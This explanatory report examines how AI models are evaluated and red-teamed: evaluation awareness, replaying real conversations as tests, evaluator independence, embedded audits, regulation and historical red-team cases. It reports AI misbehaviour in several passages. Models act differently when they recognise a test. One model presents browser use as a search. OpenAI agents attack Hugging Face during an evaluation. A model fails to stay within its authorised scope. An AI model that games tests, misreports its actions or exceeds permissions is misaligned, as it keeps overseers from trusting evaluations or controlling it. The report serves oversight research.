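Researchers usually measure how well a model can tell tests from real conversations by showing it transcripts of both and asking which are which. The score is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In 2025, Needham and colleagues found scores of up to 0.83 among nine leading models. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models with better-chosen questions and found scores from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest model scored highest in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI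 and Google families.

A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it unprompted, but some models do. The same paper recounts that the testing organisation Apollo Research saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet reason about being tested in up to a third of certain runs in 2025. Anthropic reported that the rate of such remarks by Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it.

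It is less clear how much recognising a test changes what models do. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarises evidence on both sides. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. This shows that a model can behave differently when it recognises a test, but the researchers had trained this one to do so. Knecht and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning models act much the same whether or not they say they are in a test.

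*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a leading model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator thought the results were unreliable. That seems better than reporting no problems and mentioning the doubt in a footnote.

In the worst case, a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, so the tests it recognises provide no evidence about how it behaves otherwise. If it recognises 95% of 3,000 tests, only 150 count, and the rule of three gives an upper limit on the failure rate of 1 in 50 instead of 1 in 1,000. Running more tests of the same kind is a slow way to bring that limit back down.

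Researchers inside AI companies disagree with some outsiders about how bad the problem is, or at least emphasise different parts of it. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that OpenAI's Dan Selsam wrote that developers are "losing the ability to evaluate" how models act when they believe nobody is watching. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit, told NPR that it's very difficult to learn much about other settings from tests. But he also thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that current models don't game their tasks in pursuit of any very long-term goal. He may well be right about current models, and Selsam is talking about where models are heading.

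Some developers have responded by looking inside the model. Anthropic and others have found patterns of internal activity associated with recognising a test, and have shown that weakening these patterns changes safety-relevant behaviour. If a model behaves worse once it no longer seems to recognise the test, its earlier clean results made it look safer than it is.

OpenAI's reply is to make the tests look like real use by building them partly from real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations, removed the old model's last answer, and had a new model write a replacement. An AI judge then looked for bad behaviour. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

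When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to spot tests, it flagged at least 98.9% of the transcripts from every group of traditional tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. Often the format, such as an exam-style question, gave the test away. GPT-5.2 flagged the replayed conversations at close to the same rate as real ones. OpenAI adds that many of its older tests also draw on real traffic and don't have this problem.

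The method has a mixed record as a forecast. Most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the rate that users later experienced. But GPT-5.4 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator and presented this as a search, which happened 21 times more often than predicted. The researchers attribute this error to differences between the simulation and the live product, which they think they can reduce. They also calculate that a replay would have revealed the behavior before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to show it. That is encouraging because the behavior wasn't on anybody's list, although the researchers already knew about it when they checked.

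Replaying old conversations can't show what people will do with abilities that the old model lacked. Like any random sample, it can also miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not show up in a simulation of one million. The chance of seeing it at least once is a little under 10%.

Outsiders can't repeat the exercise properly, because only the developer has the conversations. Predictions based on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's own recent data. An outside evaluator could therefore still learn something useful from public data, but the company that wants to release the model has the best evidence about it.

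## Who tests, what they may see and whether anyone acts

A company that wants to release a model usually decides who tests it, what they may see and what to do about their findings. The developer of the council's chatbot would have the same control if it hired the red team itself. Testers might be less critical if they hope for another contract, and they are less likely to notice that the training penalised encouragement if they can't see how the developer trained the chatbot. Even a good finding won't help Maria unless the developer acts on it.

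### Critics who mean it

The simplest way to get a critic is to appoint one. Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, and her colleagues tested whether an appointed critic works as well as someone who really disagrees.

In experiments published in 2001, small groups discussed a problem. In some groups, one member argued for a minority opinion they sincerely held. In others, the experimenters openly asked a member to argue for the minority position as a devil's advocate. In one experiment, people who faced a devil's advocate tended to think of more arguments for what they already believed. Another, *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, compared the sincere dissenter with three versions of the devil's advocate, which differed in what the group knew about the advocate's own opinion. The sincere dissenter led people to produce more and better solutions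 than any of the three.

Nemeth's explanation is that a sincere dissenter takes a social risk, so the others have to consider why anyone would take it. They know that a devil's advocate will stop when the exercise ends, and may feel they have dealt with the objection by listening politely. This is plausible, but the experiments measured thoughts and proposals in short discussions among people who would never work together, so they don't show that sincere critics prevent more accidents than devil's advocates do.

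Appointed critics still seem to be better than none. Charles Schwenk, a management researcher, combined the results of earlier experiments in a 1990 meta-analysis. The experiments compared three ways of preparing people for a decision:

- In the *expert approach*, people receive a recommendation and nobody criticises it.
- In *devil's advocacy*, somebody attacks the recommendation without having to offer another one.
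- In *dialectical inquiry*, somebody builds a rival plan on opposite assumptions, and the two plans are debated.

Devil's advocacy led to better decisions than the expert approach. The evidence for dialectical inquiry, in which the critic proposes a complete alternative, was less clear. This suggests that a red team can be useful without proposing one. Most of these results came from laboratory tasks with answers that researchers could score, and few boards face decisions like that.

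Schwenk's and Nemeth's results are compatible. An organisation can't order an employee to be sincere, but it can look for people who already have doubts. The council's benefits adviser has spent years watching eligible people give up, so her worry about a cautious chatbot is sincere.

When critics are chosen for their doubts, as the CIA's Team B was, their verdict is weak evidence. The council should therefore judge them by the examples they find.

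### Questions that leaders avoid

Zenko's *Five Red Team Insights for Leaders and Practitioners* describes what he learned from officials, officers and executives after publishing a book on red-teaming. He found that leaders will accept a red team that examines workflow or organisational structure, but resist one that examines the "vision, analogies, assumptions" behind the work. They are also happier to study an enemy or a competitor than themselves, and many companies that pay professionals to analyse rival firms often have nobody paid to analyse their own.

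According to Zenko, almost every senior leader claims to value dissent, but few encourage it, partly because they assume that someone will warn them of any serious problem in time. Junior staff often told him after his talks what was wrong where they worked and how much they wanted to red-team it. When he followed up, none reported having done so.

These impressions come from talks and interviews, not a survey, and Zenko limits them to red teams that challenge decisions, rather than those that try to break into a building or network. But they fit Majumdar and colleagues' complaint that AI red-teaming has narrowed to finding flaws in finished models.

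### Evaluators who need the company

A *third-party evaluator* is an organisation outside the developer that tests the developer's systems or safety practices. Being outside the developer helps an evaluator to be independent but doesn't guarantee it.

METR, the non-profit that investigated the attack on Hugging Face, takes no payment from AI companies apart from free use of their products. NPR reports that METR has disclosed that this free use, and its work with unreleased models, give it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. Some of its staff also have close personal relationships with people at AI companies. Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British safety consultancy and has worked on nuclear safety, told NPR that such connections are hard to avoid because people with the necessary expertise will probably have met. Only a few dozen evaluation organisations exist worldwide.

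Anthropic's first choice for a closer kind of evaluation, the consulting firm Accenture, has more obvious business ties to it. Anthropic named Accenture in September 2026, and Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and that Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that anyone doing this job shouldn't have other significant business with the company they evaluate. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own money.

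An evaluator that accepts no money can still fear losing access. METR and Redwood Research, the other non-profit in the Hugging Face investigation, acknowledged this in their report. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), they worried about deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents, and this affected their decisions about drafting and redaction. They stood by their findings and said that, apart from OpenAI's redactions, they had removed nothing important to their conclusions. Their candour makes the report more believable, but readers can't tell what a team without that worry would have written.

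### Time, models and records

Several evaluation organisations have adopted AEF-1, a voluntary standard under which an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models know about biology, agreed to five days with OpenAI's Astra model before its release. According to NPR, SecureBio reduced the scope of its work to fit that schedule, but then got four days. Palisade Research, another evaluator, told NPR that outsiders often hear about a release only 10 to 14 days in advance.

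Four days of testing may be enough to find out whether a model knows a list of dangerous facts. But to find a harm that isn't on a list, testers need to explore, follow up odd results and try to repeat them, and four days leaves almost no time for that.

Evaluators also need to see more than the version that customers get. A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of a model at one point in its training. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing only the last checkpoint, shortly before release, is too little:

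- A company may use a model internally for months before releasing it, and some of the worst accidents could happen then.
- The danger depends on the company's procedures as well as its model, for example on whether its monitoring covers every place where the model runs.
- A model may recognise that it is in a test.

Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, argues that no test of the final checkpoint could have caught the Hugging Face attack, which began much earlier in development. That seems right about this attack, since OpenAI's agents carried it out during an internal evaluation. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion, because it hoped to be hired for the closer evaluation it was recommending. But the experiments with planted flaws also suggest that evaluators need deeper access.

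Evaluators need records as much as they need access to the model. Without records, they can find that a model misbehaves but often can't work out why, or how often it has already happened. METR and Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack, but spent six days over three visits because they noticed gaps in the data. They received a more complete set of transcripts only for the last visit. They praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them.

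The investigators had access to a million transcripts, but this was less useful than it sounds because they had only six days, far too little time to read them. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes their admission that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement was "significantly worse" than that of human researchers. One investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

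### The right to publish

An evaluator who finds a serious flaw needs to be able to tell people about it. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed days later that they should have "editorial independence".

Two unnamed people told Reuters that as late as 5 October, OpenAI and Anthropic were privately seeking strict control over publication because the companies feared that reports would reveal trade secrets. One of them said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October. Anthropic replied that this account didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it already knew would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to approve reports by firms that were new to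 it. OpenAI said it would redact confidential information but wasn't asking to approve whole reports. It said evaluators could disclose that it had made major redactions.

The companies' worry is reasonable, because a person who spends months inside Anthropic and then joins a team inside OpenAI could carry valuable ideas across without meaning to. The measures discussed in the talks included banning evaluators from working inside two companies at the same time and having company employees watch them work. But there are few evaluators in the world, and such a ban would leave even fewer to choose from. Employees are also unlikely to raise a safety complaint in front of a colleague assigned to watch.

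Trade secrets are also difficult to separate from evidence. If a company's new training method causes its models to deceive people, the method is both a trade secret and the most important part of the finding.

According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI published seven principles for outside assessors in September, one of which gives the company time to fix a problem before the assessors publish it. Security researchers have worked this way for decades, because criminals can exploit a flaw that is published before it is fixed. This reason for delay is weaker when the danger is that the model acts on its own, because the harm doesn't depend on a criminal reading the report. Customers already using the model might also want to know about the problem straight away.

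### A pledge and three dismissals

In September, Amodei pledged to go beyond the usual tests by letting outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with access like an employee's. These *embedded evaluators*, as people in the industry call them, could watch training, talk to staff and examine how the company uses its models. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. At the end of that month, both companies signed a White House accord that includes independent evaluation but doesn't specify how it should work.

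In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that the company accused them of breaking its rules on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed OpenAI had dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak to outsiders, and he worried that OpenAI would "cut corners on safety behind closed doors".

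OpenAI disputed this. It said it was committed to embedding outside assessors and was about to finish their contracts.

Both accounts could be largely true. An employee can break a confidentiality rule while trying to help an evaluator, and outsiders haven't seen the messages, so they can't judge how serious the breach was or whether the company would have overlooked it in another context. Either way, an engineer who has watched three colleagues lose their jobs over information they shared has good reason to say less to the next evaluator or auditor.

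### What the November agreements allow

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company. Their tasks differ considerably.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Known limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
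| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR had proposed; a second assessment isn't settled |
| Transluce | How good OpenAI's own alignment tests are, and what they leave out | About six weeks; no publishing of results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

(*Reinforcement learning* is the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its answers. *Alignment* means that a model does what its developers intend.)

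Apollo's task comes closest to a conventional audit, because the two sides agreed in advance which claims it would check. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists them as four questions about *subversion*, meaning attempts by a model to undermine its own or its successors' alignment or control. They ask whether training encourages subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has happened when OpenAI used its models internally, and whether OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind it. Answering all four could still miss a harm unrelated to subversion. METR has more freedom to look for something unexpected, since it can set its own priorities within the training run it has been given.

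The terms on publication are more generous than the October reports suggested. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi quotes Apollo's summary. Apollo will publish two reports covering its methods, conclusions and limitations, including any questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it is evidence for the conclusions, but may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. If evidence is removed, Apollo may explain how its absence affects the conclusions.

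Apollo faces tighter limits on publishing what employees tell it. If an engineer mentions, for example, that a monitoring program was switched off for a week, Apollo can't publish that unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way, such as from the program's logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal.

Apollo's most valuable right may be the right to describe what it couldn't see. If Apollo reports that it found no subversion but had no access to half of the training, readers should be reassured only about the half it could see.

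### Whether this is employee-like access

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo can hold substantive conversations only with people OpenAI has approved, and it has to involve OpenAI first if anyone else approaches it. Von Arx's best argument is that employees tell outsiders what they are missing. An evaluator limited to approved interviewees can ask good questions about problems she already suspects, but she probably won't hear from the person who would have told her about one she doesn't.

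OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the programme, wrote that the company was giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use". ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's promise of source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with the researchers responsible.

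This is much more access than SecureBio got in its four days but less than an employee has, so OpenAI has not yet kept Altman's promise. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, argues that no investigation is truly independent if the company approves the investigators and decides what they may see. By that standard, almost no private audit is independent, since the client normally agrees the scope and grants the auditor access. But an accountant who can't see the sales ledger can refuse to sign the accounts, and AI evaluators have no equally familiar way to refuse.

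Thezvi welcomes the four choices and the work they will do, but notes that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. An ordinary audit would suit that job. The check matters because a company can have an excellent safety policy that its staff are too busy to apply.

In early December, Apollo became part of the argument. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), relaying TechCrunch's reporting, describes a public exchange between Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, and Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief. Meinke said that OpenAI wasn't giving the access it had promised and had interpreted the evaluation as covering only one part of one model's training. Nightingale's researchers predicted that Apollo would probably have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion.

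Chen said Meinke had misrepresented the access OpenAI initially planned to give, and was disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence decisions while talks were still under way. The evaluators had access to OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including its transcripts and monitors, and were in contact with staff. Apollo could also ask for more access.

Neither man named a specific request that OpenAI had refused, so outsiders can't tell who is right. They seem to agree that the access so far centres on a single run. That might be enough to determine whether this run encouraged subversion, but it can't show whether OpenAI's training does so in general. Assessing a model's behaviour in internal use requires different records.

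Outside evaluators have nonetheless produced useful findings without full access. In November, METR published a report on how much Anthropic uses AI to speed up its own research. According to NPR, the report led to new concern in the field and calls for regulation.

### A war game with a second start

A red team can have independence and access and still change nothing. In the summer of 2002, the US military held Millennium Challenge, a war game to test new ideas about how to fight. It cost about $250 million and involved more than 13,000 people, some in the field and some at computers. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the red side, which represented an unnamed country in the Persian Gulf.

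Van Riper sent orders by motorcycle courier because the blue side expected to listen to his communications. When the blue fleet sailed into the Gulf, he attacked first, with a mass of missiles and small boats. By the computers' count, he sank 16 ships, including an aircraft carrier, losses that would have killed thousands of sailors in a real war.

The organisers restored the fleet and started again. They then restricted what the red side could do, for example by making it leave air-defence equipment where the blue side could destroy it. Van Riper gave up his command in protest and later complained that the military would claim to have proved ideas it had only rehearsed.

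The organisers had a good reason to restart. They had thousands of troops in the field for about three weeks, and ending the game on the first day would have left most of the planned experiments undone. Defenders of the exercise also argue that the simulation was unfair to the fleet, because it put the ships unrealistically close to shore and gave small boats missiles too heavy for them to carry.

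Neither argument justifies the restrictions in the second half. If the simulation had exaggerated the attack, the organisers could have corrected it and let Van Riper try again. The military later acknowledged in its report that the organisers had constrained the red side until the outcome was scripted. The blue side's victory was therefore almost no evidence for the new ideas, though officials cited the exercise to support them. Six years after the exercise, General James Mattis ordered the command that had organised it to stop using one of the main ideas it had tested. He cited Israel's 2006 war in Lebanon as evidence, so the war game may have had little to do with his decision.

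The council would make the same mistake if it reset its chatbot after the adviser's first finding, told her not to ask about irregular hours, and announced that the second round had gone well. An organisation may have good reasons to continue a test after an early failure, but it still has to include that failure in the result.

### The Israeli devil's advocates

After the 1973 war, Israeli intelligence created a permanent unit for dissent that was better protected than most red teams. The colonel who leads it reports directly to the head of military intelligence rather than to the head of the research department, whose assessments the unit challenges.

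On 21 and 26 September 2023, the head of the unit wrote to senior military and political leaders to warn of a possible attack by Hamas. Hamas attacked on 7 October and killed about 1,200 people. The dates of the warnings became public in 2024.

It isn't clear how much the leaders could have done with the letters. A warning that Hamas may attack is much less useful than a warning that it may break through the fence at dozens of points on a particular weekend, and public accounts don't show that the letters were nearly that specific. In hindsight, people also tend to remember the warnings that came true. In 2008, a previous head of the unit said that its dissenting assessments had not often been right. He gave one exception, Israel's withdrawal from southern Lebanon in 2000, when the unit expected a calmer border than other analysts did.

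The unit could have done its job well and still have that record, because it was supposed to argue for possibilities that most analysts thought unlikely, and unlikely things usually don't happen. But a leader who hears dissent on every subject, from people ordered to dissent, learns to acknowledge it without changing course. This is Nemeth's problem with devil's advocates on a much larger scale.

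A warning can be dismissed even when the person giving it sincerely believes it. According to a November 2023 New York Times report, an Israeli intelligence analyst warned in July that a Hamas exercise closely matched an attack plan Israel had obtained. Nobody had assigned her to disagree. A colonel praised her work but considered the scenario imaginary.

One possible remedy is to agree beforehand what a warning should trigger. For example, the leaders could have decided to send a few more soldiers to the border for two weeks after any warning from the unit about Gaza. A precaution that cheap can be justified even if the unit is usually wrong, but a country that calls up its reserves for every warning will soon be unable to afford it.

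### Findings that changed the plan

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the public release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters reports in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI did so because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope. For instance, an AI agent with permission to repair one program might also change others.

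This is a clear improvement on OpenAI's decision to launch GPT-4o despite its testers' doubts. The testers were OpenAI's own staff, so internal testers can change a company's mind. But the circumstances were unusually favourable. OpenAI's agents had broken into another company two months earlier, and OpenAI had just paused other work after a further incident, so a failed launch would have been exceptionally embarrassing. OpenAI also released another model soon afterwards. By early December, thezvi's *AI #197* described GPT-6.2 Astra as the latest frontier model. The new version number doesn't show whether OpenAI had fixed the problem by then.

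GiveWell, a non-profit that recommends charities to donors, had a less dramatic reason to change its mind. It estimates how much good a charity does per dollar, for example by preventing deaths from malaria, and publishes its calculations. It then had its researchers red-team the case for its top charities.

They found several kinds of mistake, which GiveWell lists publicly. It hadn't properly allowed for people who would have got the same help elsewhere. It hadn't estimated how programmes affect one another. For example, preventive malaria medicine helps a child less if a bed net already protects them. It had also consulted too few outside experts and done too little to check whether raw data looked plausible.

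GiveWell set out to correct both its estimates and the way it does research. These findings were fairly easy to act on because its recommendations are based on calculations. If a quarter of the people who receive nets would have bought their own, GiveWell can include that in the calculation and see whether the charity still looks better than the alternatives. The council can't use the adviser's finding about the chatbot in this way until it decides how much weight to give a discouraged claimant relative to a mistaken claim.

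GiveWell examined its own work, using staff who probably share many of its assumptions. They could ask whether bed nets save as many lives as GiveWell thought but, as Zenko would expect, were less likely to ask whether counting lives is the right way to choose a charity. Donors who disagree can at least adapt the published calculations.

### What companies do with outside findings

These cases are too few and too memorable to show how often findings lead to action. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 study from Harvard's Belfer Center, tried to count how often they do.

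Stephen Casper and three colleagues collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published on leading AI models between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 separate findings. The researchers kept the 211 that were adverse, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and could be a safety hazard under AI companies' safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk.

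They then searched for a public response from the company. To count, a response had to be a specific measure in proportion to the risk, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access, and the company had to credit the finding for it. They found no such response for 154 of the 179 findings (86%).

Companies may have acted on some of the 154 serious findings (86%) that the study counts as getting no response. A company that reads a report and changes how it trains its next model has done what the evaluators wanted, but the finding still falls in this group if the company never mentions the report. Companies acted on 14% of the serious findings if they fixed none of the 154, and on 57% if they quietly fixed half. Public evidence can't show which figure is closer. The study concludes only that there is limited public evidence that companies consistently respond in a way outsiders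 can verify.

The sample could also be biased in either direction. It leaves out problems that evaluators reported privately and companies fixed before release. Counting those would make companies look better. It also leaves out findings that contracts stopped evaluators from publishing, and outsiders don't know what happened to those.

Governments did little more than companies. The study found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one of these cases involved binding action.

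The researchers compared AI evaluators with the bodies that oversee food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They recommend formal arrangements for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up. The early mock attacks on American nuclear plants had arrangements for access but few for the other four.

The council could adopt a small version without waiting for a law. Its contract could require the developer to answer each serious finding in writing within a month, saying what it will change or why it won't. The adviser could then test the repaired chatbot with the same 40 households and some new ones the developer hasn't seen, and publish both sets of results.

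## When red-teaming itself becomes a checklist item

Suppose the council adds "A red team has tested it" to its checklist for the chatbot. The developer has two engineers spend an afternoon trying and failing to make the chatbot swear. The developer can then truthfully tick the box, even though the chatbot will still put Maria off applying for help with her rent.

Red-teaming is useful because no list limits what the team may look for, but regulators and companies now include red-teaming in their checklists. They have a good reason, since a company in a hurry will drop a safety practice that nobody requires. But once companies benefit from completing the item, they face the same pressure as with any other checklist item to produce evidence of safety instead of making the system safer.

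### How red-teaming became a best practice

In 2023, Schuett and colleagues surveyed experts for their paper *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*. They asked how companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people across most kinds of mental work) should manage the risks. According to Feffer and colleagues, 98% of respondents somewhat or strongly agreed that these companies should commission external red teams before deploying powerful models.

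That remarkable agreement is evidence only of red-teaming's popularity. Red-teaming has no settled definition, so the respondents may have had different exercises in mind, which worried Feffer and colleagues. President Biden's executive order, since revoked, added to the demand for red-teaming by telling federal agencies to write guidelines for it.

The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) treats outside testing as an indicator for comparing AI companies. It describes one developer whose terms let outside testers choose their own methods, from manual red-teaming to automated tests. But the developer's staff rated the severity of the harms and wrote the reports.

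### What the rules require

The EU AI Act's *Article 55* has applied since 2 August 2025 to companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk". These are the most capable models, whose effects could spread widely enough to damage public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The companies must evaluate these models using "standardised protocols and tools" that match the state of the art. As part of this, they must carry out adversarial testing and keep a record of it. Article 55 doesn't use the word "red-teaming" or require testers from outside the company.

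The article's demands for standardisation and adversarial testing are hard to combine. A protocol is standardised if different people would carry it out in the same way, while a good adversary does something the protocol's designers didn't expect. A company could read the article as a request to run the same known attacks on every new model, which would be a benchmark.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted, handles this better because it requires open-ended testing rather than red-teaming by name. Companies that sign it promise that their evaluations will "include open-ended testing of the model" to find "unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties". The Code lists red-teaming only as one example of a method, alongside benchmarks and sets of questions. A signatory that only reran five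 hundred old attacks would break its promise even if it called the exercise red-teaming.

The search is open only up to a point, because its purpose is to understand a systemic risk that the company has already identified. Every signatory must consider four:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour.

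Signatories must also look for other risks, and the code suggests examples such as risks to public mental health. A company that overlooks a risk at this stage may never run an open-ended test that could reveal it.

The code also defines "state of the art" unusually, as the forefront of research, governance and technology that "goes beyond best practice". Signatories therefore can't defend a weak evaluation by pointing out that their competitors' evaluations are just as weak. Today's forefront will be ordinary in a few years, so the definition works only if somebody keeps track of how the forefront moves. Signatories have to reassess their safety frameworks at least once a year.

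The code's first draft called for "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", according to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large-scale models in first draft*. The final text is more specific, requiring signatories to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test the model, with exceptions, for instance if the model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed. It suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, five times as long as SecureBio had with OpenAI's Astra, and evaluator qualifications such as a relevant PhD or three years' work in the field. A benefits adviser could qualify through work experience, but a claimant like Maria probably couldn't.

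Signing the code is voluntary. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a European Commission web page, lists 21 organisations that have signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, plus xAI, which signed only the safety and security chapter. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with Article 55 and show the Commission that it does so by other adequate means. Even for signatories, the code states that following it isn't conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

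The White House accord of September 2026 is also voluntary, and it is so vague about independent evaluation that outsiders would find it hard to show that a company had violated it.

| Text | What it requires | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Adversarial testing, which the company must document | Yes |
| EU code of practice, on evaluations | Open-ended testing, with red-teaming as one possible method | Only a promise by signatories |
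| EU code of practice, on outsiders | Tests by qualified independent evaluators, with exceptions | Only a promise by signatories |
| White House accord | Independent evaluation, method unspecified | No |

### The charge of security theatre

Security theatre is a measure that makes people feel safer without making them much safer, such as a guard who looks into every bag but wouldn't recognise a bomb. When Feffer and colleagues used the term about AI red-teaming, they had examined six exercises:

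- Microsoft's on Bing Chat
- OpenAI's on GPT-4
- DeepMind's on Gopher
- Anthropic's on two versions of Claude
- the DEF CON contest.

"Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?" compares what each exercise was meant to find, which version of the model the team tested, who the testers were, how much time and access they had, and what happened afterwards.

The public learned little about most of the six red-teaming exercises. Organisers published specific examples of harmful behaviour in only three of them, and a full set of attacks in only one. They usually disclosed what they had paid crowdworkers, but not what the experts or the computing had cost. Companies often didn't say how they had fixed the problems, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the fixes had worked.

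All six exercises found problems, and none led to a decision not to release the model. A company that finds a fault and fixes it has no need to cancel the release, but readers had to trust that the faults had been fixed. Feffer and colleagues also suspect that an internal team may never recommend blocking a release because of its conflicting interests, while an external team might recommend it but has no power to insist. OpenAI's later decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests is a single counterexample.

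Companies have a legitimate reason for some of the secrecy, since a published attack can help the next attacker. That doesn't explain why they didn't disclose costs, which Feffer and colleagues think would be fairly safe to publish. Other organisations need cost figures to judge whether they could afford a similar exercise.

Their criticism of red-teaming as "security theater" applies only to people who offer it, as public documents define it, as an answer to every possible risk. They accept that companies may be using it effectively in private, and they describe evaluations so far as "necessary but perhaps insufficient tests of safety". The exercises also found harms that other tests seemed to have missed, so they weren't purely for show. Red-teaming becomes theater when people announce that a red team has tested a model and let the public assume that the model is now safe.

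The six cases date from 2023 or earlier, and the researchers could include only publicly disclosed exercises. The cases are good evidence that a company could get away with saying very little, but poor evidence of what companies do today.

### When red-teaming works

Researchers from Data & Society, a non-profit research institute, attended the DEF CON contest and interviewed people involved in AI testing. In *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms*, Friedler, Singh and colleagues concluded that red-teaming works when the organisers have defined the flaws clearly, outsiders can access the system and learn the results, and other kinds of assessment accompany the exercise. Somebody must also have set aside staff and money to fix what the team finds. Red-teaming fails when people disagree about what counts as a flaw, when the process is closed, or when the organisers want a "seal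 of approval".

The demand for clearly defined flaws seems to rule out looking for unlisted harms. Friedler and colleagues themselves criticise the DEF CON organisers for fixing all 21 challenges in advance, which kept participants from finding "unknown unknowns". For this reason, some participants thought the event wasn't really red-teaming.

The two positions are easier to reconcile if red-teamers can define the flaw after searching. The council's benefits adviser had to explore without a target before the team could define discouragement precisely enough to count it. If she had had to name the flaw first, she would probably have picked one of the ten items already on the council's list.

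Friedler and colleagues also argue that red-teaming can't effectively assess harms that arise from how people use AI in society, or complex ideas such as fairness. They are right that red-teaming can't settle such questions, but they underestimate its ability to find relevant evidence. Microsoft's red team could show which sex an image generator gave to bosses and secretaries, though not what a fair generator would draw. The conditions are sensible, but they come from fieldwork and interviews, and nobody has tested whether exercises that meet them find more harms.

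### The model and everything around it

Majumdar and colleagues argue that red-teaming focuses too narrowly on models. They would keep today's tests, which they call "micro-level", and add "macro-level" red-teaming at seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. They want everyone involved, including lawyers and managers, to ask what the organisation has done or not done that could lead to real-world failure.

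At the inception of the council's project, for example, a red team could ask what residents do now when they aren't sure whether they qualify. If they phone an adviser who usually tells them to apply anyway, the council would learn that its chatbot has to replace encouragement as well as information. During development, the team could notice that the training penalises only one of the two possible mistakes. At retirement, it could ask who will answer residents' questions if the council has dismissed the people who answered them before the chatbot. A team that arrives a week before launch is too late for the first two checks and unlikely to think of the third.

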